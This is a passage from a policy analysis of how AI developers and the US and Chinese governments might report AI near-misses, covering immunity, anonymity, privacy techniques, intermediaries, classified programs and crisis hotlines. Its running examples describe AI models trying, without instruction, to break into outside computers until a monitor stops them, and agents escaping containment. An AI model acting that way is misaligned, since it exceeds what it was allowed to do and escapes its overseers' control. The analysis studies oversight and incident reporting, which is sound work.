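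A weaker version of the cartel members' race could happen inside Developer A. Its engineers know about the near-miss, and a testing contractor might too. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year, and they might also find it. If Developer A lost its protection as soon as one of these people told the authorities, it would have a reason to report first. Under present law these insiders would be slow to report, because California's whistleblower rules cover only reports of either a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, and a blocked intrusion may involve neither.

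Protecting only the first company to report would also be a mistake. Once one member of a cartel has confessed, prosecutors need less from the rest. But if two developers had near-misses because of the same faulty testing tool, the second report would show that the problem extended beyond one company.

### What American cyber law promises

Congress has already written use immunity for companies into law. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies in sectors such as energy and finance to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24. Courts may not admit the report as evidence, and regulators generally may not punish the company using information they obtained only through the report. The report is also exempt from disclosure under freedom-of-information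 law.

The duty to report starts only when CISA issues a final rule. The agency missed its deadline of October 2025 and moved it to May 2026. Even a rule issued on the new date would be too recent to show whether the protections lead companies to report more. The law also excludes events that threatened a computer system without compromising it, so Congress would have to extend the law to cover Developer A's near-miss.

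### Would immunity be abused?

Immunity could reward carelessness, because a developer that can avoid every fine by filing a report has less reason to pay for secure test environments. This is a good argument against full immunity but a weaker one against use immunity, under which a careless company still risks a fine if evidence turns up elsewhere. A safe harbor can also exclude recklessness and repeated violations, much as aviation's waiver does.

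The harder case is a developer that reports a flaw, leaves it in place and later has a serious accident. The report would be the best proof that the developer knew about the danger, but strict use immunity would keep it out of court. A sensible law would end the protection if the developer fails to repair the flaw within a set period.

Immunity also worsens the problem of trivial reports, because companies may report everything to protect themselves. If five developers each blocked and reported 200 suspicious actions a day, the receiver would get 365,000 reports a year, about three times as many as NASA gets from American aviation. Reviewing mandatory cyber reports could cost CISA billions of dollars over ten years, according to an estimate that Bommasani and colleagues cite. They recommend starting with a narrow definition of what to report and widening it as the agency learns, since broad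 criteria in other fields have sometimes buried the important reports.

A narrow definition could still include some near-misses. Developers might file a separate report for each attempt to enter an outside system and send only quarterly totals for lesser events. Arnold and Llerena similarly favor periodic reports for many events. If a quick report would interfere with containing the damage, they favor a simple notice first and a fuller account later. They would also let companies anonymize and combine their reports.

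Companies might also use reports to shield evidence from courts. Developer A could attach 300 pages of embarrassing logs to its report and then claim that the law protects all of them. The 2022 cyber law largely prevents this, because it protects only the report and documents created solely to prepare it. A court can still obtain the original logs from the company's servers.

Derivative-use immunity is much easier to abuse than the weaker form of use immunity. If Developer A named 40 internal documents in its report, the regulator would have to prove that it had found each of them some other way. The weaker form is therefore a better choice for AI companies, combined with a rule that a report gets no protection if the company files it after learning of an investigation.

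Developer A may not fear legal penalties enough for immunity to change its decision. It has broken no reporting law, and the possible fines are small for a large company. Its main risks in reporting are leaked information, a delayed release and bad publicity, which immunity would not prevent. Immunity would matter more to a developer whose model had got in, because that company could face real charges.

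### A no-fault clause between states

One government can't prosecute another in its courts as it would a company, so immunity has no direct equivalent between states. But a government that notifies a rival has to worry that the rival might demand compensation, impose sanctions on the developer, tighten export controls or publicly present the message as a confession.

The European code's principle could help with the last of these. The United States and China could agree that a notification is not an admission of fault by the sending government or the developer. They already accept a similar principle for air accident investigations under Annex 13. A no-fault clause would be most useful for early warnings, when the sender can only guess at the cause and doesn't want to be held to that guess.

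A no-fault clause would do little about the other drawbacks of reporting. In the earlier calculation for a single near-miss, it would have to cut the political embarrassment from 1 to below 0.2 to change the decision by itself, which is too much to expect of one sentence in an agreement.

The two governments could add a form of use immunity by promising not to rely on a notification when they prosecute or sanction a developer. They could still act on evidence from other sources. No court would enforce the promise, and a government that broke it could say its evidence came from spies whose work it refuses to discuss. The sender could respond only by sending fewer notifications. Officials also can't promise full protection, because a private company might still sue and disclosure law may later force an American agency to publish what it holds, as the flight 5735 records showed.

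Notifying a rival can also weaken the confidentiality that persuades developers to report to their own government. A developer will disclose less if it expects its report to reach Beijing. California's law lets the state forward a report to federal officials but sets no rule for what they may tell another country. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission and member states to share information with non-EU countries with which they have signed confidentiality agreements. Such an agreement may be enough between allies, but few developers would trust one signed with a rival. The American government could instead promise to share only a general version of the report abroad, in wording the developer had approved.

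## Can anonymity or an intermediary protect the reporter?

Leaving Developer A's name out of a report does little good if the reader can guess it. Suppose the report could have come from any of six companies, the number of members in the Frontier Model Forum. With no other clue, a reader should give each a one-in-six chance of being the sender. If the report mentions that an outside contractor ran the test, and only two of the six use such contractors, the chance for each of those two rises to one half. If one of them then postpones a release, and the reader thinks this makes it three times as likely as the other to be the sender, its chance rises to three quarters.

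NASA receives 10,000 or more aviation reports each month, so a detail that fits only one in a hundred of them still leaves about a hundred possible senders.

Removing names also can't hide which country a report came from. If Washington warns Beijing about a near-miss, Beijing will assume that an American developer had it. Anonymity might protect the company, but the government would still face political embarrassment. An intermediary that pooled reports from both countries could hide the country as well, if both sent a fair number.

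### How much detail is safe?

*Beyond Predictable Paths*, which draws on 23 experts, lists what investigators need to know after an attack on an AI agent, including the agent's messages and written reasoning, changes to its memory, the tools it used and the permissions it had. Most of these would identify Developer A at once. The paper therefore separates the evidence a developer should keep from the part it should disclose. For disclosure, it suggests standard forms with no free text, and categories broad enough that each contains several reports.

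With only a few developers, the categories would have to be very broad. Suppose six developers each file four near-misses a year, for a total of 24 reports. A form with four questions and three possible answers to each allows 81 combinations. If the answers are spread evenly, about 75% of the reports will have a combination that no other report shares. Cutting the form to two questions leaves nine combinations, and only about 7% of reports will be unique. But a two-question form might cover only the type of task and the cause, leaving out the remedy and the method of detection.

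A publisher could withhold any category with fewer than three reports, but a competitor could get around this rule by filing two invented reports in a category. If the category then appears, the competitor knows that somebody else filed a real one. The publisher can prevent this by checking who sends each report, but then the senders are no longer anonymous to the publisher.

### Adding noise to the counts

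A publisher can also blur its figures on purpose. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for doing this. It limits how much a reader can learn about whether any one report exists:

P(published result, if the report exists) ≤ e^ε × P(same result, if it does not)

The same limit applies with the two cases swapped. A lower value of the privacy parameter ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. When ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so a reader who gave a 50% chance that Developer A had filed a report could raise that estimate to at most 73% after seeing the published count.

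The usual method adds random noise to the true count, drawn from a distribution with its peak at zero, called the Laplace distribution. The noise has a standard deviation of

√2 × (number of reports to hide) / ε

With ε at 1, hiding one report requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. If Developer A filed three reports and wants to hide all of them, the standard deviation rises to about 4.2. If the true count is three, the published count will be wrong by more than three only about 5% of the time with the smaller amount of noise. With the larger amount, this happens 37% of the time, so the published count would often be below zero or above six, and readers could not tell a quiet year from a bad one.

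The smaller amount of noise would not protect Developer A properly. If all three reports are its own, the published count could multiply the odds a reader assigns to their suspicion by at most about 20, up from 2.7, so a 50% suspicion could become 95%. Frequent publication also weakens the protection, because a reader can average several noisy versions of the same count.

Differential privacy works well for large counts. If the true count were 300, noise of 4.2 would be an error of less than 1.5%. But an engineer couldn't learn what to fix even from an exact count, so this method is more useful for measuring how common near-misses are than for preventing them.

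### Computing a total without a collector

Noise hides a report from the public, but somebody must first collect the true figures. Companies have often refused to give data on cyber losses to a third party because hackers might steal it or staff might disclose it by accident, according to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*. Secure multi-party computation removes the need for a collector by letting several parties calculate a total without showing each other their inputs.

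Suppose three developers had two, zero and five near-misses. Each splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other two developers.

| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 14 | −9 | −3 | 2 |
| Developer B | 6 | 3 | −9 | 0 |
| Developer C | −4 | 11 | −2 | 5 |
| Sum of the column | 16 | 5 | −14 | 7 |

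Each developer adds up the column of pieces it holds and announces only that sum. The three sums, 16, 5 and −14, add up to 7, the correct total. Developer A received 6 from B and −4 from C, and neither piece reveals the sender's number. Real systems choose the pieces from a very large range so that a piece reveals nothing about the sender's number.

The total can still reveal something. Developer A knows its own number, so it learns that B and C had five near-misses between them. If A and B share their numbers, they can work out C's. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) states that the method protects everything except what a party can infer from the result.

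Companies have used this kind of calculation for cyber losses. *SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that combines multi-party computation with a form of encryption that allows calculations on still-encrypted data. MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* reports that seven large companies contributed data on 50 security incidents, although a later paper by the MIT team counts six companies. Each company then used its own secret key to help unlock the answer, and the keys unlocked nothing else.

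The first results identified three kinds of security failure that had each cost the group more than $1 million. One was communication over unauthorized ports, the network equivalent of unlocked doors. Every company had said it blocked such ports. One of the researchers concluded that even well-understood defences can fail. Some companies may also have overstated theirs, but the researchers could not check because they could not look at the individual answers.

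A second study, *Mind the Gap* by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, had the same limit. It collected losses from 25 American companies for January 2021 to June 2023, along with each company's rating of its own defences. The researchers could see sums, averages and the number of incidents in each range of losses, but no single company's record, so they could not clean the data in the usual way. The platform checked each file before accepting it, which can catch a damaged file but not a false number. An honest mistake can also spoil the result. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* notes that one company in the earlier test had entered its data in the wrong format.

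No version of this method can force participants to enter true data. If Developer C enters zero instead of five, the announced total is two instead of seven. C can add the missing five to get the real total, but A and B are misled. An ordinary collector could at least ask C for its records.

Anonymity is also harder to protect in small groups. *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis by Magrefty, showed that the platform's totals could reveal sensitive information about individual companies, and that existing privacy methods were inadequate for small datasets. One of his two proposed remedies adapts randomized response, an old survey technique. In its basic form, each developer privately flips a coin before answering a question such as "Did you have more than two near-misses?" If the coin lands heads, the developer answers truthfully. If it lands tails, the developer flips again and lets the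 second flip decide the answer. Because a "yes" may have come from the coin, it proves little about the developer that gave it.

Analysts can correct for the coin tosses, but with only six developers the basic form is very imprecise. If three of the six would truthfully answer "yes", the estimate has a standard error of about two developers. Magrefty's version is designed to lose less information, and he considers it feasible for small datasets. But Reynolds told MIT News that the team would need 70 or 80 companies to put a price on the failure of particular defences, and there are far fewer frontier developers.

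### Who could hold the reports?

To pass on the lesson as well as the number, somebody has to read Developer A's report, question its engineers and write a version that is safe to share, which a trusted intermediary could do. Wei and Heim distinguish anonymous reporting from confidential reporting, in which the receiver knows the reporter's identity but keeps it secret. Confidential reporting suits a small industry better, because the receiver can ask follow-up questions and reject invented reports. Wei and Heim also note that a system rarely succeeds at both collecting lessons and punishing those responsible, which is a reason to keep the intermediary separate from any regulator.

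The table compares four candidates. None currently collects near-miss reports from both American and Chinese developers, so the entries are partly judgements about how each would work.

| Intermediary | Who controls it | What it could pass on | Who could compel it to hand over a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| International organization | Its member states, including both rivals if they join | Conclusions and general lessons, as its founding agreement allows | Usually no national court, if it has the normal legal immunity |
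| A third state's AI safety institute | That state's government | What its law and its agreements with developers allow | That state's courts, parliament and ministers |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its member companies, all American-owned | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities, to its members | American courts and Congress |
| Scientific body | Its own council, or a government if it is state-run | Lessons in wording the reporter has approved | Courts in the country where it keeps its records |

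The Frontier Model Forum already runs an exchange. It plays no part in mandatory incident reporting, so members can share information with it without filing a report to a regulator. But a Chinese developer that used it would be revealing its weaknesses to American competitors, and an American court could demand the documents.

If the two governments chose a third state carefully, its safety institute would have technical staff and no domestic frontier developer to favour. Beijing would probably assume that Washington could see anything held by a close American ally such as Britain. Singapore, which has working relations with both, would be more plausible. Thurnherr warns that companies may withhold information from a safety institute that shares it too widely, especially if the institute cannot compel them or does not know what to ask for. This would be a bigger problem for an institute abroad,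 which would have no legal power over American or Chinese developers and would lose its only source of reports after one serious leak.

Scientists from both countries already write about AI safety together, and a scientific body could judge a report on its technical merits. But it would be the weakest of the four at resisting governments. Few scientific bodies have secure ways to store secrets, and officials can question their members when they return home.

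Any of the four could protect reporters better by keeping less information. NASA returns the pilot's contact details, so it cannot disclose them later. An AI intermediary could destroy Developer A's original report once both had agreed on the wording of the lesson. A court or a spy would then find only the general lesson. But nobody could check whether that lesson was accurate, which would matter if the first explanation turned out to be wrong, as Anthropic's did in 2026.

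### When do states trust an organization with secrets?

Governments have sometimes given international organizations information that the governments would not make public. In the 1990s the United States helped set up a war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia but at first withheld intelligence that linked senior leaders to atrocities. Publishing such intelligence can backfire. After Germany released drone photographs, Serbian leaders went back to the killing sites and destroyed mass graves. The tribunal later adopted procedures to protect confidential evidence, and the United States then supplied intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević.

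The political scientists Carnegie and Carson describe a "disclosure dilemma" in *Secrets in Global Governance*. A state would gain from revealing what it knows about a violation of international rules, but publishing the information would let others adapt in ways that harm the state. An international organization can help by receiving the details in secret, checking them and publishing only its conclusions. By Carnegie and Carson's count, almost half of international organizations have some process for handling sensitive information.

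The arrangement works only if the organization stores secrets securely and has a reputation for expert and unbiased judgement, and if the state has something to gain when the conclusion becomes public.

Secure storage is harder between these two rivals than in most of the cases in the book. Carnegie and Carson find that the organizations they studied rarely leak, but part of their evidence comes from interviews with practitioners, some of whom have a reputation to protect. One interviewee admitted that member states expect a few countries known for cyber espionage to breach some of his organization's systems. Carnegie and Carson reply that secrecy need not be perfect, because the system still keeps out most states. That would not reassure Developer A, because the United States and China both have large intelligence services and each is the state the other most wants to keep out.

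In December 2012, somebody leaked a graph to the Associated Press. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) then warned that the IAEA would seriously damage its credibility unless it carefully checked and handled information from outside sources.

An organization might meet the condition of expert judgement over time. The IAEA employs specialists who can check a government's claim against satellite images and the agency's own inspections. A similar organization for AI could test some warnings on openly available models, but it would have to recruit people who understand frontier models, and many of them work for the developers whose reports they would judge.

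Near-misses mostly fail the third condition. States use these organizations chiefly to expose rivals' violations or to clear themselves. Carnegie and Carson expect a state to stay silent when the information would incriminate itself or a friend, however well the organization keeps secrets, and a near-miss report describes the sender's own failure. Some organizations do receive sensitive information that states provide about themselves. One is the organization that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, but its members have accepted a treaty duty to declare that information. Secrecy makes such a duty easier to accept but doesn't remove the need for it.

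The best statistical evidence on protecting reporters is of limited use for AI. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) studied intelligence that states gave to the IAEA. According to a summary by PoliSciData, they found that states shared more after the agency became better at protecting it, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. But the agency had also become much keener to find hidden facilities after the 1991 Gulf War, when it emerged that Iraq had concealed a large weapons program, so better secrecy may explain only part of the change. The intelligence was also about other countries' secrets, which makes the result weak evidence on whether governments would report their own.

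The theory fits Developer A much better if the near-miss has caused a dispute. If Beijing suspected espionage and wanted to see the logs, as in the earlier example, neutral experts could examine them in confidence and announce only whether the logs supported the American account. Carnegie and Carson cite a 1998 case in which Brazil accused Canada of unfairly subsidizing its aircraft industry. Canada held back much of the information that could have helped clear it because the details were sensitive.

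They also argue that a state can't solve the problem by removing the sensitive details and publishing the rest, because others will doubt a claim they can't check. The argument is convincing for an accusation or a denial, but less so for a safety lesson, which the recipient can test for itself. An intermediary is therefore most valuable when one government has to convince the other of what happened.

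### The suspected leak from Microsoft's program

Microsoft has long shared dangerous technical details with companies in China. Its Active Protections Program, launched in 2008, gives security companies early notice of flaws in Microsoft products so they can prepare protection for their customers. Members sign agreements not to disclose what they learn. About a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the program in 2025, according to Windows Central.

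In July 2025 attackers broke into more than 400 organizations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. One was the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, although the US Department of Energy said the effect was minimal. Microsoft had notified program members of the problem on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro told Reuters that someone in the program had most likely used the information to build the attack.

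The timing supports his suspicion but doesn't prove it. A researcher had demonstrated the flaws at a hacking contest in Berlin in May, according to Red Hot Cyber (2025), so the program was not the only possible source. Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked the details but declined to name a suspect. There is no confirmation of a leak by Microsoft in the accounts cited here.

Microsoft restricted the program anyway. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that the change covers members in countries, including China, where companies must report flaws to their governments. Those members no longer receive sample code showing how to exploit a flaw, but instead get "a more general written description", and only when Microsoft releases the fix.

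In 2012 Microsoft expelled one Chinese member, Hangzhou DPtech, for leaking sample attack code in violation of its agreement, according to Cyber Security News, and other Chinese companies stayed in the program. But in 2025 Microsoft named nobody and restricted every member subject to the same kind of law, including any that had kept its promise. An AI intermediary that suspected a leak but could not trace it would face pressure to do the same, and a whole country could lose access because of one recipient.

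The new rule also makes Chinese customers less safe, because their security companies can no longer prepare before a fix is released. AI developers could avoid some of this harm by handling software flaws differently from general safety advice. If Developer A's near-miss exposed a flaw in a testing program that companies in both countries use, an intermediary should tell the program's maker first and everyone else when the fix is ready. Advice to check test environments for hidden internet routes is much less useful to an attacker, so the intermediary could send it to developers in both countries on the same day.

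## Can classified military and intelligence programs report at all?

Suppose an intelligence agency installs Developer A's model on a classified network to help its analysts study foreign computer systems. Without instructions, the model starts to break into a computer in China, and a monitor stops it before it gets in. The cause and the remedy are the same as in Developer A's own test, but far fewer people will hear about this near-miss, and most of them would commit a crime by telling anyone else.

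### What classification adds to commercial secrecy

An engineer who describes a near-miss to outsiders without her employer's permission mainly risks her job and a lawsuit. But under American law, someone who knowingly gives an outsider classified information about communications intelligence can go to prison for up to ten years. An intermediary in Singapore couldn't lawfully receive an intelligence agency's report unless an authorised official released it, and that official may never hear about the near-miss.

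The program's existence may also be secret. Developer A is publicly known to build AI models, so it can still hide something useful by leaving the model's name out of a report, but an agency may be unable to admit that it has such a model at all. For the most sensitive military programs, the law lets the Defense Secretary inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each congressional defense committee. The Pentagon is guarded even about weapons whose existence is not secret. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson said the department could not comment on its review of any particular autonomous weapon.

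Few people have both a security clearance and enough knowledge of frontier models to judge a near-miss. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The office that helps teach Pentagon staff the department's guidelines for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

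Developer A's engineers know the model best, but they may not find out what it did. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. An army has good reason to want this control. But if the agency also withholds its logs from Developer A, the company may keep selling a model with a fault the government has already seen.

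### Where AI laws stop

The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", so a system that both an army and a bank use is still covered when the bank uses it. The Council of Europe's convention on AI has a broader exclusion: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." It also lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security interests.

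American rules have similar gaps. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, a White House procurement memo of December 2025 can require companies to disclose extra controls on a language model's output, but it doesn't apply to national security systems. These are the government computer systems used for intelligence, military and classified work. Ortega's proposed reporting duty would not apply either, since the agency's model is not publicly deployed.

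These exemptions all allow a government to report a near-miss, but they leave the decision to the officials who run the program, whom a report might embarrass.

### How the near-miss would move through the US government

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions for some defensive systems. The armed services must also watch for changes in a weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing.

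The directive excludes cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system, so it covers neither the agency's model nor the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo.

Trump ordered the directive updated by early September 2026 and reviewed every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy had never had a fixed revision schedule before. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by mid-November, so the public can judge only the January 2023 version.

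A second memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), covers the cybersecurity of national security systems and is more relevant to the agency's near-miss. It gives the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to recommend which incidents agencies must report. A committee then has 60 days to adopt the recommendations, and agencies have another 60 to change their rules. If each step took the full 60 days, agencies would still be changing their rules in early December 2026.

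Whether agencies must report a blocked intrusion will depend on the thresholds. They must report qualifying incidents to the NSA director or to one of three chief information officers, who oversee military, intelligence and civilian systems. If the model was running inside the NSA, the director could receive a report about his own agency. The White House says the memorandum gives nobody authority to interfere with the methods needed for intelligence collection or covert action.

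The AI memorandum defines "AI incident response" as handling degraded performance or lost data in AI systems, including malfunctions and attacks. This definition may not easily cover a model that breaks into computers nobody asked it to enter, since the model's performance may not be degraded. The term also does not appear in the memorandum's orders. The White House did require a policy on AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, and a classified annex, both due in early September. The annex may contain a rule on near-misses, but outsiders could not read it.

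Congress can learn about a near-miss in a classified program in several ways. Agency heads must keep the congressional intelligence committees informed, including about any "significant intelligence failure". The agency could argue that its near-miss was not a failure because the monitor worked. An employee who disagreed could take an "urgent concern" to the intelligence community's inspector general, an internal watchdog, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The Director of National Intelligence then has seven days to send a credible complaint to the committees. This process can take three weeks, which is soon enough to share a lesson from the near-miss but too late to prevent a crisis with China.

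The defense committees have a narrower right to information. Section 1061 of the 2026 defense authorization law requires the Pentagon to notify them when it waives Directive 3000.09, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. This requirement covers decisions to set aside a safeguard, not incidents in which one nearly failed.

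The Department of Homeland Security has a looser waiver rule. Under a policy that took effect in September 2026, its chief AI officer may waive any requirement, even a ban on a particular use. The officer must document the reasons, and the policy covers the department's intelligence units, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. A critic quoted in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* objects that Congress gets no notice and that the waivers never expire.

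| Route | What starts it | Who hears | Does it cover the agency's near-miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Development or use of an autonomous weapon | Senior Pentagon officials | No |
| Section 1061 | A waiver of the directive | Defense committees | No |
| NSPM-12 | An incident above a set threshold | NSA director or a chief information officer | Depends on the threshold |
| Intelligence oversight law | A significant failure | Intelligence committees | Only if the agency considers it significant |
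| Inspector general | An employee's complaint | The inspector general, then the committees | Possibly |

All these routes depend on someone noticing the event first, so an agency that doesn't monitor a model will have no near-misses to report, however good its rules are. In the GAO's survey, officials from three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment, and officials from six said their teams had identified risks in using them in the field. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage.

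The reporting routes also stop within the US government. A senator who learns of the near-miss in a classified briefing is not permitted to tell Beijing. Even allies may hear little. In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Defense Secretary whether, and how often, allies received briefings on autonomous weapons deployed in or passing through their territory.

### What is publicly known about China

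China publishes much less about its military and intelligence systems. Its Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to separate rules from the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they would not cover a model used only inside an intelligence agency. China may have strict internal rules on reporting near-misses, but outsiders have no good way to tell.

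China has no opposition legislators who can publish a letter questioning the defence minister. News of a near-miss could still reach China's leaders quickly, because the commission sits directly above the armed forces. But a short chain of command doesn't guarantee that the lesson spreads, as the Leningrad accident showed.

### Two investigations of the same crash

In military aviation, investigators can learn from accidents in secret without ruling out punishment. After a serious crash, the US Air Force normally holds two investigations. The first is a safety investigation, whose only purpose is to prevent another crash. Its investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the Air Force may not use statements made under that promise, or the investigators' conclusions, to discipline anyone or to defend itself in court. The second is a legal investigation, which takes its own testimony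 and usually produces a public report. Both can use physical evidence such as wreckage and flight recorder data.

This amounts to use immunity for a pilot who admits that she misread an instrument. The Supreme Court upheld this protection in 1984 in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.*, ruling that the Air Force could withhold confidential statements from a safety investigation. The makers of a pilot's ejection equipment had requested the statements under freedom-of-information law after he was injured and sued them.

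The findings can go to other units that fly the same aircraft. Allies with the same aircraft also need to know about a fault, and the Air Force can warn them without handing over the confidential testimony.

An intelligence agency could copy most of this arrangement. Both investigations could use the model's logs and written reasoning, as they would flight recorder data. Interviews with staff would be confidential, so an analyst could admit that she had dismissed two earlier alerts and explain why. The logs might record the dismissals but not her reasons.

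Other military and intelligence agencies could also use the lesson. The White House ordered these agencies to start sharing models and data with each other, so a fault found in one could exist in several. Finding investigators would be harder, though a planned reserve of AI experts from outside the government could supply some if they already had security clearances when the near-miss happened.

The Air Force can't easily ignore a crash, because an aircraft is missing and the crew is often dead. But when a monitor stops an AI model from entering an outside system, the head of an intelligence agency could simply not order an investigation. A rule that automatically starts one in every such case would remove that choice.

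The Air Force's system protects witnesses from their own government but doesn't settle what a foreign government may learn. An agency could still share the remedy without describing the event. Ortega wants a government agency to be able to make all relevant developers improve their safeguards after an incident. Officials could then order every American developer to check its test environments for hidden internet routes, without revealing that a classified model had found one. Chinese developers would probably read the order too. The order should also explain what can go wrong, because a rule without an explanation is easy to ignore, as Chernobyl showed.

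### The smallest useful notice

If the model's attempt left traces on the Chinese computer, Beijing may find them and suspect an American attack. A safety lesson sent months later through American developers would not help. Washington would need to notify Beijing and would want to say as little as possible.

There is some precedent for such notices about secret programs in the nuclear powers' declarations under the voluntary clause of the Early Notification Convention.

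In the shortest notice for AI, an agency would say that an accident occurred, that it is not an attack, and that it is contained. The first claim is easy to establish and reveals little. The third is the most likely to be wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents reached the internet only days after the company had taken a compromised system offline. An agency could have to withdraw a claim of containment within a week. It can say with more confidence that it has shut the model down.

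"It is not an attack" is hard to believe from an intelligence agency, because breaking into Chinese computers is part of its normal work. The agency can make a more precise claim from its own logs, that nobody instructed the model to do this. A better notice would therefore be:

*An American AI system tried to enter a computer in China on Tuesday. Nobody instructed it to do so. We have shut it down.*

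This notice leaves out the agency, the model, its task and the method. A Chinese engineer would learn almost nothing from it, but its purpose is to prevent a misunderstanding. If the attempt never left the agency's own network, there is no misunderstanding to prevent, so no notice is needed.

### Would Beijing believe it?

Suppose Chinese investigators find the traces and think there is a 90% chance that the intrusion was deliberate. Washington sends a notice after 80% of real accidents. It also sends a false one after 20% of deliberate intrusions that it thinks China has noticed. Before the notice, the odds of a deliberate intrusion are 9 to 1. The notice multiplies them by 0.2/0.8:

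9 × 0.25 = 2.25

Odds of 2.25 to 1 are a 69% chance, so Beijing would still think the intrusion was probably deliberate. If Washington sent false notices after only 2% of deliberate intrusions, the chance would fall to 18%. If it sent notices at the same rate after deliberate and accidental intrusions, a notice would not change Beijing's estimate. These figures are invented, but they show why a government that uses notices as an alibi soon loses the benefit of sending honest ones.

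A notice can be more convincing if it arrives early and identifies the computer involved. A spy who has entered a computer undetected wants to stay there, so a warning that arrives before China has noticed anything is unlikely to be a cover story. The same is true of a notice that identifies the computer, since its owner can then examine it and remove any intruder. But identifying the computer may also reveal what the agency was studying. The agency could identify computers at ordinary businesses but not at missile factories, although Beijing might learn what the omission means.

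### Would it expose the program?

Even the short notice confirms that someone in the United States has a model that can attempt such a break-in. This was already public by late 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both described models that succeeded. The agency needs to hide only that this model was its own, which it can do if its notices look like everyone else's. If the incident channel carried 20 notices a year and one came from a classified program, a reader with no other clues would give each notice a 5% chance of being that one.

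This works only if every notice leaves out the sender. If commercial notices named the developer, a notice without a name would point to the government. Washington would also have to treat questions about all notices alike, since answering questions about 19 and refusing to answer them about one would reveal which was classified. If a developer published its own account of an incident, the recipient could rule out that notice, and the classified one would be slightly easier to find.

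In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a dialogue that would set up notification procedures and have separate military and non-military subgroups. Separate groups make sense for discussions between specialists, but a notice sent through the military group would reveal that it came from a military program. Notices of military and non-military events should therefore go through the same office in the same form.

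The recipient will still study every notice for intelligence. The White House ordered the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens the United States, so Beijing should expect US intelligence agencies to analyse anything it sends.

A rival may also have caused the failure. Gallego warned that adversaries could manipulate hastily deployed autonomous weapons into hitting American troops or foreign civilians, so that allies would withdraw access to their bases. If China had secretly manipulated the agency's model, a notice would confirm that the attempt had worked. The short version of the notice omits the cause, which limits what China would learn, but an agency that suspected manipulation would probably send nothing until it had ruled that out.

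## Have Washington and Beijing warned each other of danger before?

Washington and Beijing already have two emergency telephone lines, regular military talks on safety at sea and in the air, and some contact between their space agencies. Their record with these channels is the best available evidence of how Beijing might treat a brief notice about an AI accident. For each channel, the relevant facts are whether the two sides used it, how fast, what they said, and whether it stayed open during political disputes.

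### The presidential hotline

In October 1997 Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed to set up a direct telephone line between them. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Clinton wanted to tell Jiang that the bombing was a mistake and to get help with the crowds that had trapped the American ambassador inside his embassy in Beijing. But the hotline went unused because American attempts to arrange a call failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999). The presidents did not speak until 14 May, about a week after the bombing, when Clinton expressed regret and promised an investigation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000).

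Jiang's silence was almost certainly deliberate, since he took a hotline call from Russian President Boris Yeltsin that same week. China also suspended high-level military exchanges with the United States and postponed arms control talks.

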